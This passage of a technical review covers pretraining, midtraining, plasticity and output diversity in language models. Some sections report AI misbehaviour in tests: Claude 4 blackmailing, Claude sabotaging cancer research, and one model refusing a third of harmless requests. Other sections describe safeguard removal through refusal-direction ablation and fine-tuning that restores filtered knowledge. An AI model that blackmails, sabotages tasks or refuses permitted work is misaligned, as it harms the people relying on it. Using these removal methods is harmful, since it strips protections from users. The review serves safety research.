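The results differed for jailbreaks, which all the models with reflections resisted better than the ordinary and filtered models did. At both scales, the late model resisted them at least as well as the early one. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals that post-training teaches. Sam and colleagues also found that, with ordinary sampling, safety material didn't have to come first to protect against harmful requests.

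The combined model did well on both values and jailbreaks, but it may have lost some general ability. At 3 billion parameters, the models with reflections in midtraining scored slightly lower on benchmarks, which didn't happen at 1.7 billion. Minder and colleagues say the drop could be chance, or the model could have used capacity for the persona that would otherwise have gone to facts. They report that abilities held up apart from this drop.

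They also report that the method doesn't work by making models refuse more. In tests of different kinds of reflection at 1.7 billion parameters, their models refused 13.6 to 17.2 per cent of harmless requests, while SafeLM refused 33.2 per cent. SafeLM also resisted jailbreaks better, but when they applied their own post-training to its base model, it refused 17.3 per cent of harmless requests and jailbreaks succeeded more often. Part of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from refusing more requests, whether harmful or harmless.

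The form of the reflections also mattered in the same tests. Models trained with third-person reflections or plain summaries did about as well on the constitution questions as models with ordinary pretraining. Limiting reflections to harmful documents, or to benign ones, also weakened the effect. Adding more text about ethics is apparently not enough, and the benefit seems to depend on a consistent speaker who reacts to all kinds of material.

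### What it means to rank truthfulness above creativity

The dilemmas also show which values a model favours. Each option stands for certain values, such as truthfulness for reporting the drug fraud and care for hiding it. The team treated each decision as a match between values and calculated Elo ratings for 16 values, as in chess. Truthfulness and justice rated highest in the early and combined models, while learning and creativity rated highest in the ordinary, filtered and late models.

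A high rank for creativity means that the model tended to pick the option labelled with that value when the alternative stood for another value. The rank doesn't measure whether the model's stories are varied or its ideas new, and Minder and colleagues didn't test either. A person can believe that honesty matters more than self-expression and still write original novels, so these rankings aren't evidence that early safety training makes a model less creative.

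A more direct risk to creativity is that one model wrote all 51 million reflections in one voice. The team had to revise the model's instructions to correct recurring faults, including formulaic openings. We don't yet know whether the single voice makes the finished assistant's prose more uniform.

The team measured values by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the two options in each dilemma, because the models were too weak to discuss the dilemmas reliably and often hedged or refused. This measure is also limited because, as with the multiple-choice questions about AI behaviour, a preference for the right option may not carry over to a long task the model performs by itself.

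### How firmly the persona holds

The early model's advantage in avoiding risky options depended largely on post-training conversations that matched its persona. When Minder and colleagues used the same prompts with their original answers, most of that advantage disappeared. A developer who puts a persona into pretraining therefore has to use it in the post-training examples too.

The finished assistant kept some of what the model learned early, even without further examples. The team removed every conversation that cited a given article of the constitution, then checked whether the assistant still cited it. The early model did so at 21 per cent of its usual rate, and the ordinary model never did. The early model must therefore have learned about the article in pretraining, though citing an article is not the same as obeying it.

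Refusals were much easier to remove than values. The team found the direction in the models' internal activity associated with refusing and removed it, which anyone with a copy of the parameters can do. All the models became vulnerable to jailbreaks, and those trained with reflections lost the most resistance. The team suggests that better training may give a model a clearer internal representation of harm, which is easier for an attacker to target. The early and combined models still scored best on values afterwards.

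Further training on 60,000 chemistry lessons had a similar effect. The attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on the model, and seeing safety material early gave no clear protection. Scores on values fell too, but the models that had seen safety material early still scored higher than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training restored both the resistance to attacks and the scores on values. A company that fine-tunes its own models could therefore apply this remedy with little extra data.

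### The case for adding values in midtraining

Several teams have instead trained a finished base model on documents that describe how the assistant should behave, which researchers call alignment midtraining. The main argument for it is that no set of example conversations can cover every situation. If the model first reads what the assistant values and why, it may use that description to work out how to behave in situations the examples don't cover.

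Anthropic attributes Claude 4's blackmail in tests to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests had the model acting by itself with software tools. Anthropic's researchers think Claude treated the unfamiliar scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

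Training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Most of the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation, with a narrator describing its reasoning and how it stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour in the tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

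The models also recalled the constitution less accurately when the team turned the documents into questions and answers. Anthropic's explanation is that models learn facts mainly from documents and learn how the assistant behaves from conversations. Training conversations in which the assistant recites facts the model hasn't seen before may just teach it that assistants make things up.

*Model Spec midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues, tested a similar idea with a model spec, a developer's written account of how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), by Baines, Bostock and colleagues, credits Li and colleagues with first showing that midtraining can change what a model learns from later examples, including how it behaves in cases the examples don't cover.

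Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It also improved other parts of its training over the same period, so we can't tell from the released models' better behaviour how much the documents contributed. The company's own experiments, all in post-training, suggest that the stage may matter less than the explanations. In one, training on about 30 million tokens of conversations in which the AI simply avoided misbehaving reduced the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the conversations also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas reduced the rate to about 1 per cent.

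### A charter, a profit motive and 164 examples

Baines and colleagues tested how well midtraining works when post-training is imperfect. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Its policy is either to follow a charter that ranks crews by fixed rules, such as preferring those with fewer voyages this year, or to hire the cheapest crew. The setting is artificial, but it lets the team know exactly which policy a decision follows.

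The largest model tested was GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion parameters. One copy was midtrained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then had general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. In new cases where the two policies led to different choices, the first copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The examples fit both policies, so midtraining determined which one each copy usually followed, as supporters of midtraining would predict.

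The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured the opposite policy. The charter model now followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, down from 90, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time, down from 92. In conversation, the altered charter model still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only questioned it would not have noticed the change.

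The figure of 2 per cent makes the midtraining look more fragile than it was, because the other 98 per cent of the examples contained no evidence about which policy was right. As an invented example, suppose midtraining leaves a model with odds of 9 to 1 that it should follow the charter. A charter-follower would hire the cheap crew against the rules 10 per cent of the time, by mistake, and a profit-seeker 90 per cent of the time. After n such examples the odds are

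9 × (0.1 / 0.9)ⁿ = 9 × (1/9)ⁿ

One example brings the odds to even, and a second brings them to 9 to 1 against the charter. Examples that fit both policies don't change the odds, however many there are. An ideal learner would therefore abandon the charter long before the 164th example.

This makes the result less surprising, but it is still a problem for developers because post-training data always contains mistakes. Anthropic, for example, found that the automatic scorer it used in post-training measured good conduct poorly in its blackmail-style scenarios. If such errors consistently favour one motive, even a small number could outweigh a large set of documents. More midtraining helped only slightly. Across models and amounts of text, Baines and colleagues found that the composition of the final examples affected behaviour more than the quantity of midtraining did.

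### Rules that the examples never showed

The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew. In another experiment, every example followed the charter, but only five of the rules ever decided which crew was chosen. The other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. One of these excludes crews that have already made three voyages in a week, and the other breaks certain ties in favour of crews with more deferrals.

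Models learned the five rules from the examples whether or not they had read about the charter. On the two rules missing from the examples, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19 per cent of the time without charter documents and 53 per cent with them. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26 and 37 per cent. GLM-4.5-Air's improvement of 34 points is substantial, but a safety rule is of little use if the model follows it only about half the time.

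Even this gain came partly from worked examples in the documents, such as a memo that goes through the figures for four crews and names the right one. When the team replaced these examples with general descriptions of the two rules, the gain shrank in both models. This reliance on examples matters because developers hope midtraining will cover behaviour that nobody knows how to demonstrate.

The result was worse in a second setting. The team trained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with a third truth value called Perhaps, and then fine-tuned them on examples that used half of its special rules. As fine-tuning continued, the models used the other half less and less. They may have learned that Python 4 includes only what appears in the examples.

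Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they acknowledge that companies may have better methods. Choosing crews also doesn't involve the kind of moral conflict a model would know from pretraining. A charter about fictional sailors has less support in the rest of the corpus than a rule against blackmail, so it may be easier to override.

### Real conflicts and different measurements

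The clearest disagreement is about reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that the benefit of its documents lasted through this stage, while OpenAI found that the effect of documents about aligned and misaligned AIs mostly faded. The two companies rewarded different things. Anthropic used tasks that target harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI used maths, programming and reasoning problems and left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. It also used Tice and colleagues' documents, which don't set out a constitution.

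The dispatcher experiments support OpenAI's more pessimistic result. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model with reinforcement learning on cases that fitted both policies. When the model answered without reasoning first, charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by only 8 points, compared with 34 points after training on written examples. When it reasoned first, it often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still hired the cheapest crew. Together these results suggest that midtrained values last when later rewards support them, but may not when those rewards neither favour nor penalize them.

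Studies also conflict on whether midtraining can change values at all. Minder and colleagues conclude that it's difficult to add deep values to a model after pretraining, because their late model's choices in dilemmas didn't improve. But Anthropic's documents were also added after pretraining, and they cut blackmail by more than two-thirds. The results may differ because Claude is far more capable than a model with 3 billion parameters and may learn more from a written principle. The type of text may also matter, because a story or an essay can develop a reason more fully than a 53-token comment can. The conclusion of Minder and colleagues is better supported if it's limited to small models and short reflections.

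Other results seem to conflict only because they tested different kinds of later training. The early persona kept its lead after chemistry lessons, which don't contradict its constitution, while 164 examples that did contradict the charter overrode it. Nobody has yet trained a model with an early persona on a few examples that reward the opposite values. That test would show whether starting at the first token makes values harder to override, or only helps them survive unrelated training.

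Until someone runs that experiment, midtraining has practical advantages. OpenAI chose to work at that stage partly because its risks are easier to assess than those of a change to pretraining, though it adds that the effects of earlier material might last longer. A developer who revises its constitution can also repeat midtraining in a small fraction of the time pretraining takes. If reflections were spread through the whole corpus, the developer would have to either start again or rely on post-training to override the persona the model learned first.

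## What keeps a pretrained model able to learn?

Almost every pretrained model goes through more training before anyone uses it. Developers still choose most pretraining settings by comparing the losses of base models, assuming that the one with the lowest loss will make the best assistant. That is usually a fair guide, but experiments since 2025 have found cases where a base model with slightly higher loss did better after fine-tuning. A model's plasticity, or ability to keep learning, is therefore partly separate from its loss, and a developer can damage it with settings that have nothing to do with safety.

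### Weight decay

Weight decay is a form of regularisation that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. In AdamW, a widely used program for adjusting parameters, a step has two parts:

θ′ₜ = θₜ − γₜ · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

θₜ₊₁ = θ′ₜ − γₜ · λ · θₜ

Here θ is a parameter and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. m̂ and v̂ are running averages of the parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first line moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The second pulls it towards zero, with a strength set by λ, the weight decay.

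With a learning rate of 0.0004 and the usual λ of 0.1, weight decay shrinks a parameter by 0.004 per cent per step. If the training text no longer affected that parameter, it would halve in about 17,000 steps, or about 1,700 with a λ of 1.0. Stronger decay therefore erases faster whatever the text doesn't keep reinforcing.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained five groups of models, varying only the weight decay coefficient λ within each group, and then fine-tuned all the models in the same way. Four groups were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio for a fixed amount of computation, and the fifth was trained on 140.

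| Model group | Training tokens | λ with the lowest pretraining loss | λ with the best reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5B | 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1B | 20 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4B | 80 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1B | 30 billion | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1B | 210 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The best value for fine-tuning was above the default of 0.1 in every group. It was also above the value with the lowest loss in every group except the 4B models, for which the team tried only three values.

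The fine-tuning covered twelve tasks. Six required step-by-step reasoning about subjects such as maths, medicine and biomedical research. Five tested language understanding and common sense, and the last taught the model to avoid harmful answers. Han and colleagues report that more weight decay helped in all three categories. They found the same result with other learning rates in pretraining, and with other learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay in fine-tuning. They plot the gains but don't give numbers for them.

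The group of models trained on 210 billion tokens is the best evidence that plasticity is separate from loss. Pretraining loss rose from 2.609 with a λ of 0.1 to 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0, yet the two models with higher losses did noticeably better on reasoning after fine-tuning. In the other groups, raising λ from 0.1 at first lowered the loss. Some of their gain after fine-tuning may come from a better base model, because the team measures plasticity by the final score on a task and not by the improvement.

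Stronger decay can also reduce general ability. In the 210-billion-token group, the base models averaged 61 per cent on five general benchmarks with a λ of 0.1, 60 per cent with 0.3 and 56 per cent with 1.0. The more plastic models also sometimes lost more of their earlier ability during fine-tuning, although they still tended to end with higher scores.

Han and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the effect. Simple classifiers could identify a text's sentiment or topic more accurately from the internal activity of models trained with more weight decay, so fine-tuning may only have to adjust features that are already well organised. Decay also simplified the matrices that determine which words the model relates to each other, which may favour broad patterns over details of the pretraining text. It also narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and on new text, which suggests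 the models memorised less. The experiments show that weight decay causes the improvement, but not which of these changes is responsible.

It is also unclear how much a commercial developer would gain. Olmo 3 7B had about 850 training tokens per parameter, six times the highest ratio in these tests. The best λ fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as the ratio rose from 20 to 140, and it may keep falling at higher ratios. Han and colleagues say that in very long runs a lower loss may matter more than extra plasticity.

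### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Long pretraining can reduce what a model gains from fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early Allen Institute model, and fine-tuned each on a public set of assistant conversations. The base model improved up to the last checkpoint, at 3 trillion tokens, but the fine-tuned versions didn't. The version fine-tuned from the last checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower on a test of instruction-following than the version from the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2 per cent lower on several general benchmarks. It did about as well as a version with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

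The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. When the team taught the same checkpoints to interpret images, longer pretraining kept improving that skill, and only some of the model's other abilities got worse. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so a decline might still appear with much longer training.

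To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had pretrained, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate. The team also fine-tuned the models on six tasks, using the best learning rate for each model. With enough pretraining, the 30-million-parameter models still lost more of their general language ability when fine-tuned on four of the six tasks, and they did worse at the task itself on two of the six.

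A simplified mathematical model suggests why. It describes a small linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If σₙ is the strength of the nth feature, d is the width of the network and s is the size of the noise, then learning that feature changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

(2ds² − σₙ) · σₙ

Suppose 2ds² is 0.5. For a feature of strength 2, the bound is −3, which leaves room for a large improvement. For a feature of strength 0.2, the bound is +0.06, so learning it makes the noisy network worse, even though it would improve the predictions of a network without noise. If the parameters are disturbed enough, the extra detail a model learns late in training therefore helps less than the damage it exposes the model to hurts.

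### The learning rate may be the real culprit

Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, because small final steps reduce the loss. OLMo-1B's later checkpoints therefore differed from its earlier ones in learning rate as well as in amount of text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem to this decline. They argue that it leaves a model in a "sharper" position, where the loss rises steeply if the parameters move. Near a low point, moving the parameters in the steepest direction raises the loss by roughly

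½ × sharpness × distance²

Moving a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1 at a sharpness of 20 and by 1.0 at a sharpness of 200. In plain gradient descent, training can't settle where the sharpness is above 2/γ, where γ is the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises that limit tenfold. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved this for language models, though several studies suggest it. They also cite a study by Watts and colleagues in which controlling sharpness during pretraining reduced the damage from fine-tuning.

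Springer and colleagues' small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, however long they trained, so this explanation can't rely on different final rates to account for why the longer runs were more fragile. But those runs also spent more steps at low rates, which might have given sharpness more time to build up.

Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate can also limit the damage. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared them once they fit the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal activity had moved further from that of the base model. However, Springer and colleagues found that lower learning rates can also leave a model worse at the new task.

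If the falling learning rate causes the trouble, a developer could try keeping it constant. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared a constant learning rate with several schedules that reduce it. They chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. The table shows how the constant rate performed relative to the best falling schedule on each measure, with benchmark scores in points.

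| Constant rate in | Parameters | Loss of base model | Benchmarks, base model | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| Pretraining | 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Pretraining and midtraining | 1B | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Pretraining and midtraining | 8B | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |

The constant learning rate gave a worse base model and a slightly better fine-tuned one in all four comparisons. The gains are small, and 0.3 points could easily be chance, but the fine-tuned model improved every time. Yano and colleagues also found lower sharpness in the models with a constant rate. A company that publishes base models still has a reason to lower the rate, because other people will judge those models by their benchmark scores before fine-tuning them.

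The learning-rate schedule matters for anything a developer saves for the end, including documents about how an assistant should behave. In midtraining, the rate commonly falls linearly to zero. The first half of the text then accounts for 75 per cent of the summed learning rate, and the last tenth for 1 per cent. Text in that last tenth can change the parameters only slightly, although no later midtraining text can overwrite what the model learns from it. Yano and colleagues' 8B model scored 2.5 points higher after fine-tuning when the rate stayed constant through midtraining than when it fell to zero only during midtraining. They did not test how well the model retained the midtraining material itself, so a constant rate might keep the model adaptable but also let later training erase more of that material.

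### Reasoning data from the first step

A model's ability to learn a skill also depends on whether it has practised something similar. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Front-Loading Reasoning* using worked solutions to problems in maths, science and programming, which many developers save for post-training. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text. For the other three, reasoning data made up 20 per cent of the tokens, drawn from a large, varied collection of 336 billion tokens, a small set of 1.2 million carefully chosen examples, or both.

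All four models then trained on the small, carefully made dataset. The scores below are averages. The tests after fine-tuning were harder than those for the base models, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, careful set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
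| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Adding the careful set to the large collection did not change the base model's score, but it raised the score after fine-tuning by four points. A developer who compared only the base models would have seen no reason to include the careful set.

The gap remained after reinforcement learning. The model pretrained on both kinds of reasoning data averaged 56.7, compared with 37.9 for the model pretrained on none. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, the first model solved 45 per cent and the second 12 per cent.

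Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining, but their test shows only that a moderate amount of extra fine-tuning isn't enough. After they doubled its fine-tuning data, the model pretrained without reasoning data was still behind the weakest of the three pretrained with it, though the gap had shrunk by more than half. The doubling also added less data than the roughly 200 billion tokens of reasoning the other three had already seen. It added about 4.8 million examples, which would have had to average over 40,000 tokens to match that amount, and the training setup allowed only about 32,000.

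More fine-tuning data doesn't reliably improve a model. When the team doubled a fine-tuning set of mixed quality, the average score hardly changed and the maths score fell by 4.9 points. They recommend varied data for pretraining and high-quality data for fine-tuning.

### How much to add, and when

Reasoning data takes the place of other text, so a developer has to decide how much of each to use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, using artificial facts such as "Anna's manager is Ben" and chains that combine several facts, for example to identify the employer of the sister of Anna's manager. The training data included every fact by itself but left some facts out of the chains. The study then tested whether the model could use those facts in a chain.

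For a simplified network and a large set of facts, the best share of the training weight to put on single facts is approximately

β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

When 30 per cent of facts never appear in a chain (q = 0.3), the best share is 54 per cent for chains of two steps (L = 2) and 60 per cent for chains of four (L = 4). The best share rises because longer chains use more of the training budget, which leaves less for covering facts. A small standard transformer showed the same general trend.

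Huang and colleagues then trained a model with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of maths, varying the mix of ordinary web pages and worked solutions. The loss on school maths problems was 1.785 with web pages alone, and it was lowest, at 1.608, with 20 per cent worked solutions. With worked solutions alone it was 7.513, because the model read the same 277 million tokens about 36 times and largely memorised them.

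They also varied when the worked solutions started, which is a simple form of curriculum (a deliberate order of training material). Every model trained for 10,000 steps on the same total amount of each kind of text. Delay never lowered the loss, which was 1.744 when the solutions started at once, 1.771 when they started at step 4,000, and 2.411 when they started at step 8,000. But a late start also packed the solutions into fewer steps, so the model with the longest delay trained on nothing else for the last fifth of its run. The poor result may come from that concentration as much as from the delay. The team didn't fine-tune these models, so the experiment doesn't directly test plasticity.

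In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) took three specialised datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs, and mixed each one into the pretraining text of a 1-billion-parameter model. The specialised text made up at most 5 per cent of the 200 billion pretraining tokens, which meant repeating it up to 33 times. They then fine-tuned, on the same dataset, both this model and one pretrained without the specialised text, stopping each when its loss on unseen examples began to rise.

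Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0 per cent for music, 1.5 per cent for proofs and 0.8 per cent for chemistry. The ordinary model needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as much pretraining to reach the same loss. On proofs, the model with early exposure did better than an ordinary model with three times as many parameters. It also lost less general knowledge in fine-tuning because it needed smaller changes.

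Repeating data did much less harm in pretraining than in fine-tuning, where the loss on unseen examples began to rise after about five passes through the data. Baek and colleagues suggest that the general text surrounding the specialised documents keeps the model from memorising them. This protection has limits, and although they advise developers to add specialised data as early as possible, they report that a later start works better when there is very little of it. Huang and colleagues found no benefit from delay, but they tested timing with only one collection of worked solutions, so the two results are compatible.

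Early exposure is an option only for those who can afford to pretrain. Baek and colleagues estimate that pretraining a specialised 1B model becomes cheaper than fine-tuning an existing 3B model once the model has processed about 1 trillion tokens in use. A hospital or a small company might never reach that volume, so the plasticity of models that other developers release matters more to them.

### Would an adaptable model also relearn what a filter removed?

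An attacker who fine-tunes a model on virology papers uses the same process as a hospital that fine-tunes it on medical notes. Weight decay and the learning rate act on parameters regardless of subject. Two of the reasoning tasks in Han and colleagues' experiments were medical, and more weight decay helped on those too. A model pretrained with more weight decay on data filtered to remove virology might therefore need fewer papers to learn it. This is an inference, because the experiments used ordinary subjects, not ones a filter had removed.

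The work on sharpness makes the direction of the effect harder to predict. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained, sharper models as quicker to learn new features and to forget old ones, while Yano and colleagues describe flatter models as more adaptable. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Yano and colleagues measured overall performance after fine-tuning, which depends partly on what the model retained. A sharp model might relearn virology quickly but lose much of its general ability. That loss would hinder an attacker who wanted a capable assistant, but not one who only wanted a few missing facts.

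Plasticity also helps developers install safeguards. In Han and colleagues' safety task, the fine-tuning data contained only 300 to 2,000 safety examples among 20,000 ordinary instructions, and models with more weight decay learned more from the safety examples. If these models also learn more from harmful examples, their safeguards would be easier to remove too.

For models that anyone can download, the conflict may matter little at present, since a little retraining can already restore filtered knowledge. It would matter more if a removal method made the knowledge take much more retraining to restore.

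The choice of pretraining text, unlike weight decay, can affect plasticity in one subject more than in others. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, models learned more from fine-tuning in subjects they had already seen in pretraining. If a subject has been filtered out, an attacker who fine-tunes the model on a small set of papers has to make larger changes, and the model starts to memorise the papers after a few passes. A developer could in principle raise plasticity generally and use filtering to keep it relatively low in the forget domain.

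Researchers could test whether making a model more adaptable also makes it less tamper-resistant by removing a subject from the pretraining data and training models that differ only in weight decay or learning-rate schedule. They could then count the tokens each model needs to learn the removed subject, and the tokens it needs to learn a permitted subject that is equally unfamiliar. If more weight decay reduced both counts by the same proportion, developers would have to trade adaptability against tamper resistance. If it reduced mainly the count for the permitted subject, they could make models more adaptable with little loss of tamper resistance.

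## Is variety lost in pretraining or afterwards?

Chatbots tend to give similar answers each time someone asks the same open-ended question, and their answers tend to resemble those of competing chatbots. Base models vary their answers far more, so many researchers blame post-training. Experiments from 2026 suggest that pretraining and post-training both contribute. A base model already gives some answers more often than others, and post-training can make those answers much more frequent. Hardly anyone has tested whether filtering the pretraining text for safety also reduces variety.

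### Similar answers within and across models

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. More than half asked for creative writing and 15 per cent asked for ideas. The team chose 100 of the requests and had each of 25 models answer every one 50 times.

To compare the answers, they used software that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. For k answers to one question, the average similarity is

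S = 2 / (k(k − 1)) · Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), over all pairs i < j

where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. With 50 answers there are 1,225 pairs.

When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues offer the random-pair figure only as a guide to the scale, since answers to one question share a subject and would score higher than random pairs even if 50 different people had written them.

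Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for each pair of models. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. The 25 models' 1,250 metaphors for time fell into two main groups, a larger one in which time was a river and a smaller one in which it was a weaver. The 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average. Someone who consults several chatbots for a wider range of ideas may therefore gain little.

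Making the models' choices more random increased variety only a little. At a sampling temperature of 2, with the least likely tokens excluded, similarity still exceeded 0.8 in 61 per cent of cases. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether pretraining data, post-training or text copied from other models is responsible.

### What the measures count

An average can hide very different patterns. As an invented example, suppose half of 50 answers call time a river and half call it a thief. If the similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.6 between them, the average is about 0.75. Fifty loosely related answers with no repeated idea could have the same average. Researchers therefore also count clusters of equivalent answers, or calculate an effective number of different answers called the Vendi score:

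V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λ's are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of answers. If 16 answers consist of two unrelated ideas, each appearing eight times, two of the λ's are 0.5, the rest are 0, and V is 2.

Measures of wording and meaning can give opposite results. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the base version of Olmo 3 7B with its post-trained versions on story prompts. Between the base model and the version that reasons before answering, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By these measures, the post-trained model told much the same story in more varied words. But embeddings can miss differences too, and a classifier that looks for contradictions between texts still rated the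 post-trained model's stories as logically distinct.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the most direct way to measure what post-training changes. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked several models 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and collected ten answers to each. Liu put two answers in the same cluster if at least 40 per cent of their two-character sequences matched. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used open-ended requests and grouped answers by meaning.

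| Base model and post-trained version | Type of question | Clusters in ten answers, base | Clusters in ten answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, instruct version | Factual | 9.26 | 3.58 |
| Mistral 7B, Zephyr | Factual | 9.28 | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | Factual | 9.46 | 9.31 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct version | Open-ended | 8.13 | 2.58 |

The first three rows are from Liu and the last is from Wang and colleagues. Qwen3 lost most of its variety and Tulu 3 lost almost none, so the loss depends heavily on how a developer does post-training.

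The Qwen3 result has two weaknesses as evidence about creativity. Most TruthfulQA questions are about facts, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, and a user would want the same answer every time. The answers were also limited to 40 tokens. In a check on 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the instruct model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. Liu attributes part of that increase to the measure, under which longer texts overlap less. Even at 200 tokens, the instruct model's answers to 8 per cent of the questions formed a single cluster, which almost never happened with the base model at any length.

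The Llama 3 result is more relevant to creative work. The base model was 3.15 times as diverse as the instruct version, but the instruct version's answers scored 5.95 times as high on quality (7.62 against 1.28). The quality scores came from a reward model, which is trained to imitate human preferences. The instruct answers were clearly better, but the reward model's scale has no natural zero, so the ratio doesn't show how many times better they were.

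### Which stage of post-training narrows the answers

Karouzos and colleagues tracked Olmo 3 7B through each stage of post-training on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code and stories. The model gave 16 answers to each prompt. The "Think" version reasons before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. A third group of models had only reinforcement learning. The table shows changes in the average difference in meaning between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's average.

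| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version's fine-tuning examples came from only two models, which may explain its steep early loss. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost variety. Both versions come from the same base model, so pretraining can't explain the difference between them. They ended with similar amounts of variety, but this is weak evidence of a natural minimum because one version descends from the other.

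The Think version's reasoning steps did not cause its loss of variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made it answer without them, its answers became less accurate and stayed about as similar to one another. Only the stories became slightly more varied.

In theory, preference training can narrow a model's answers quickly. Methods such as DPO aim for a model in which

p_after(y) ∝ p_before(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

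where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Liu reports a β of 0.1 for both Zephyr and Tulu 3. At that value, if two answers are equally likely at first and one has a reward 0.3 higher, it should become e³, or about 20, times as likely as the other.

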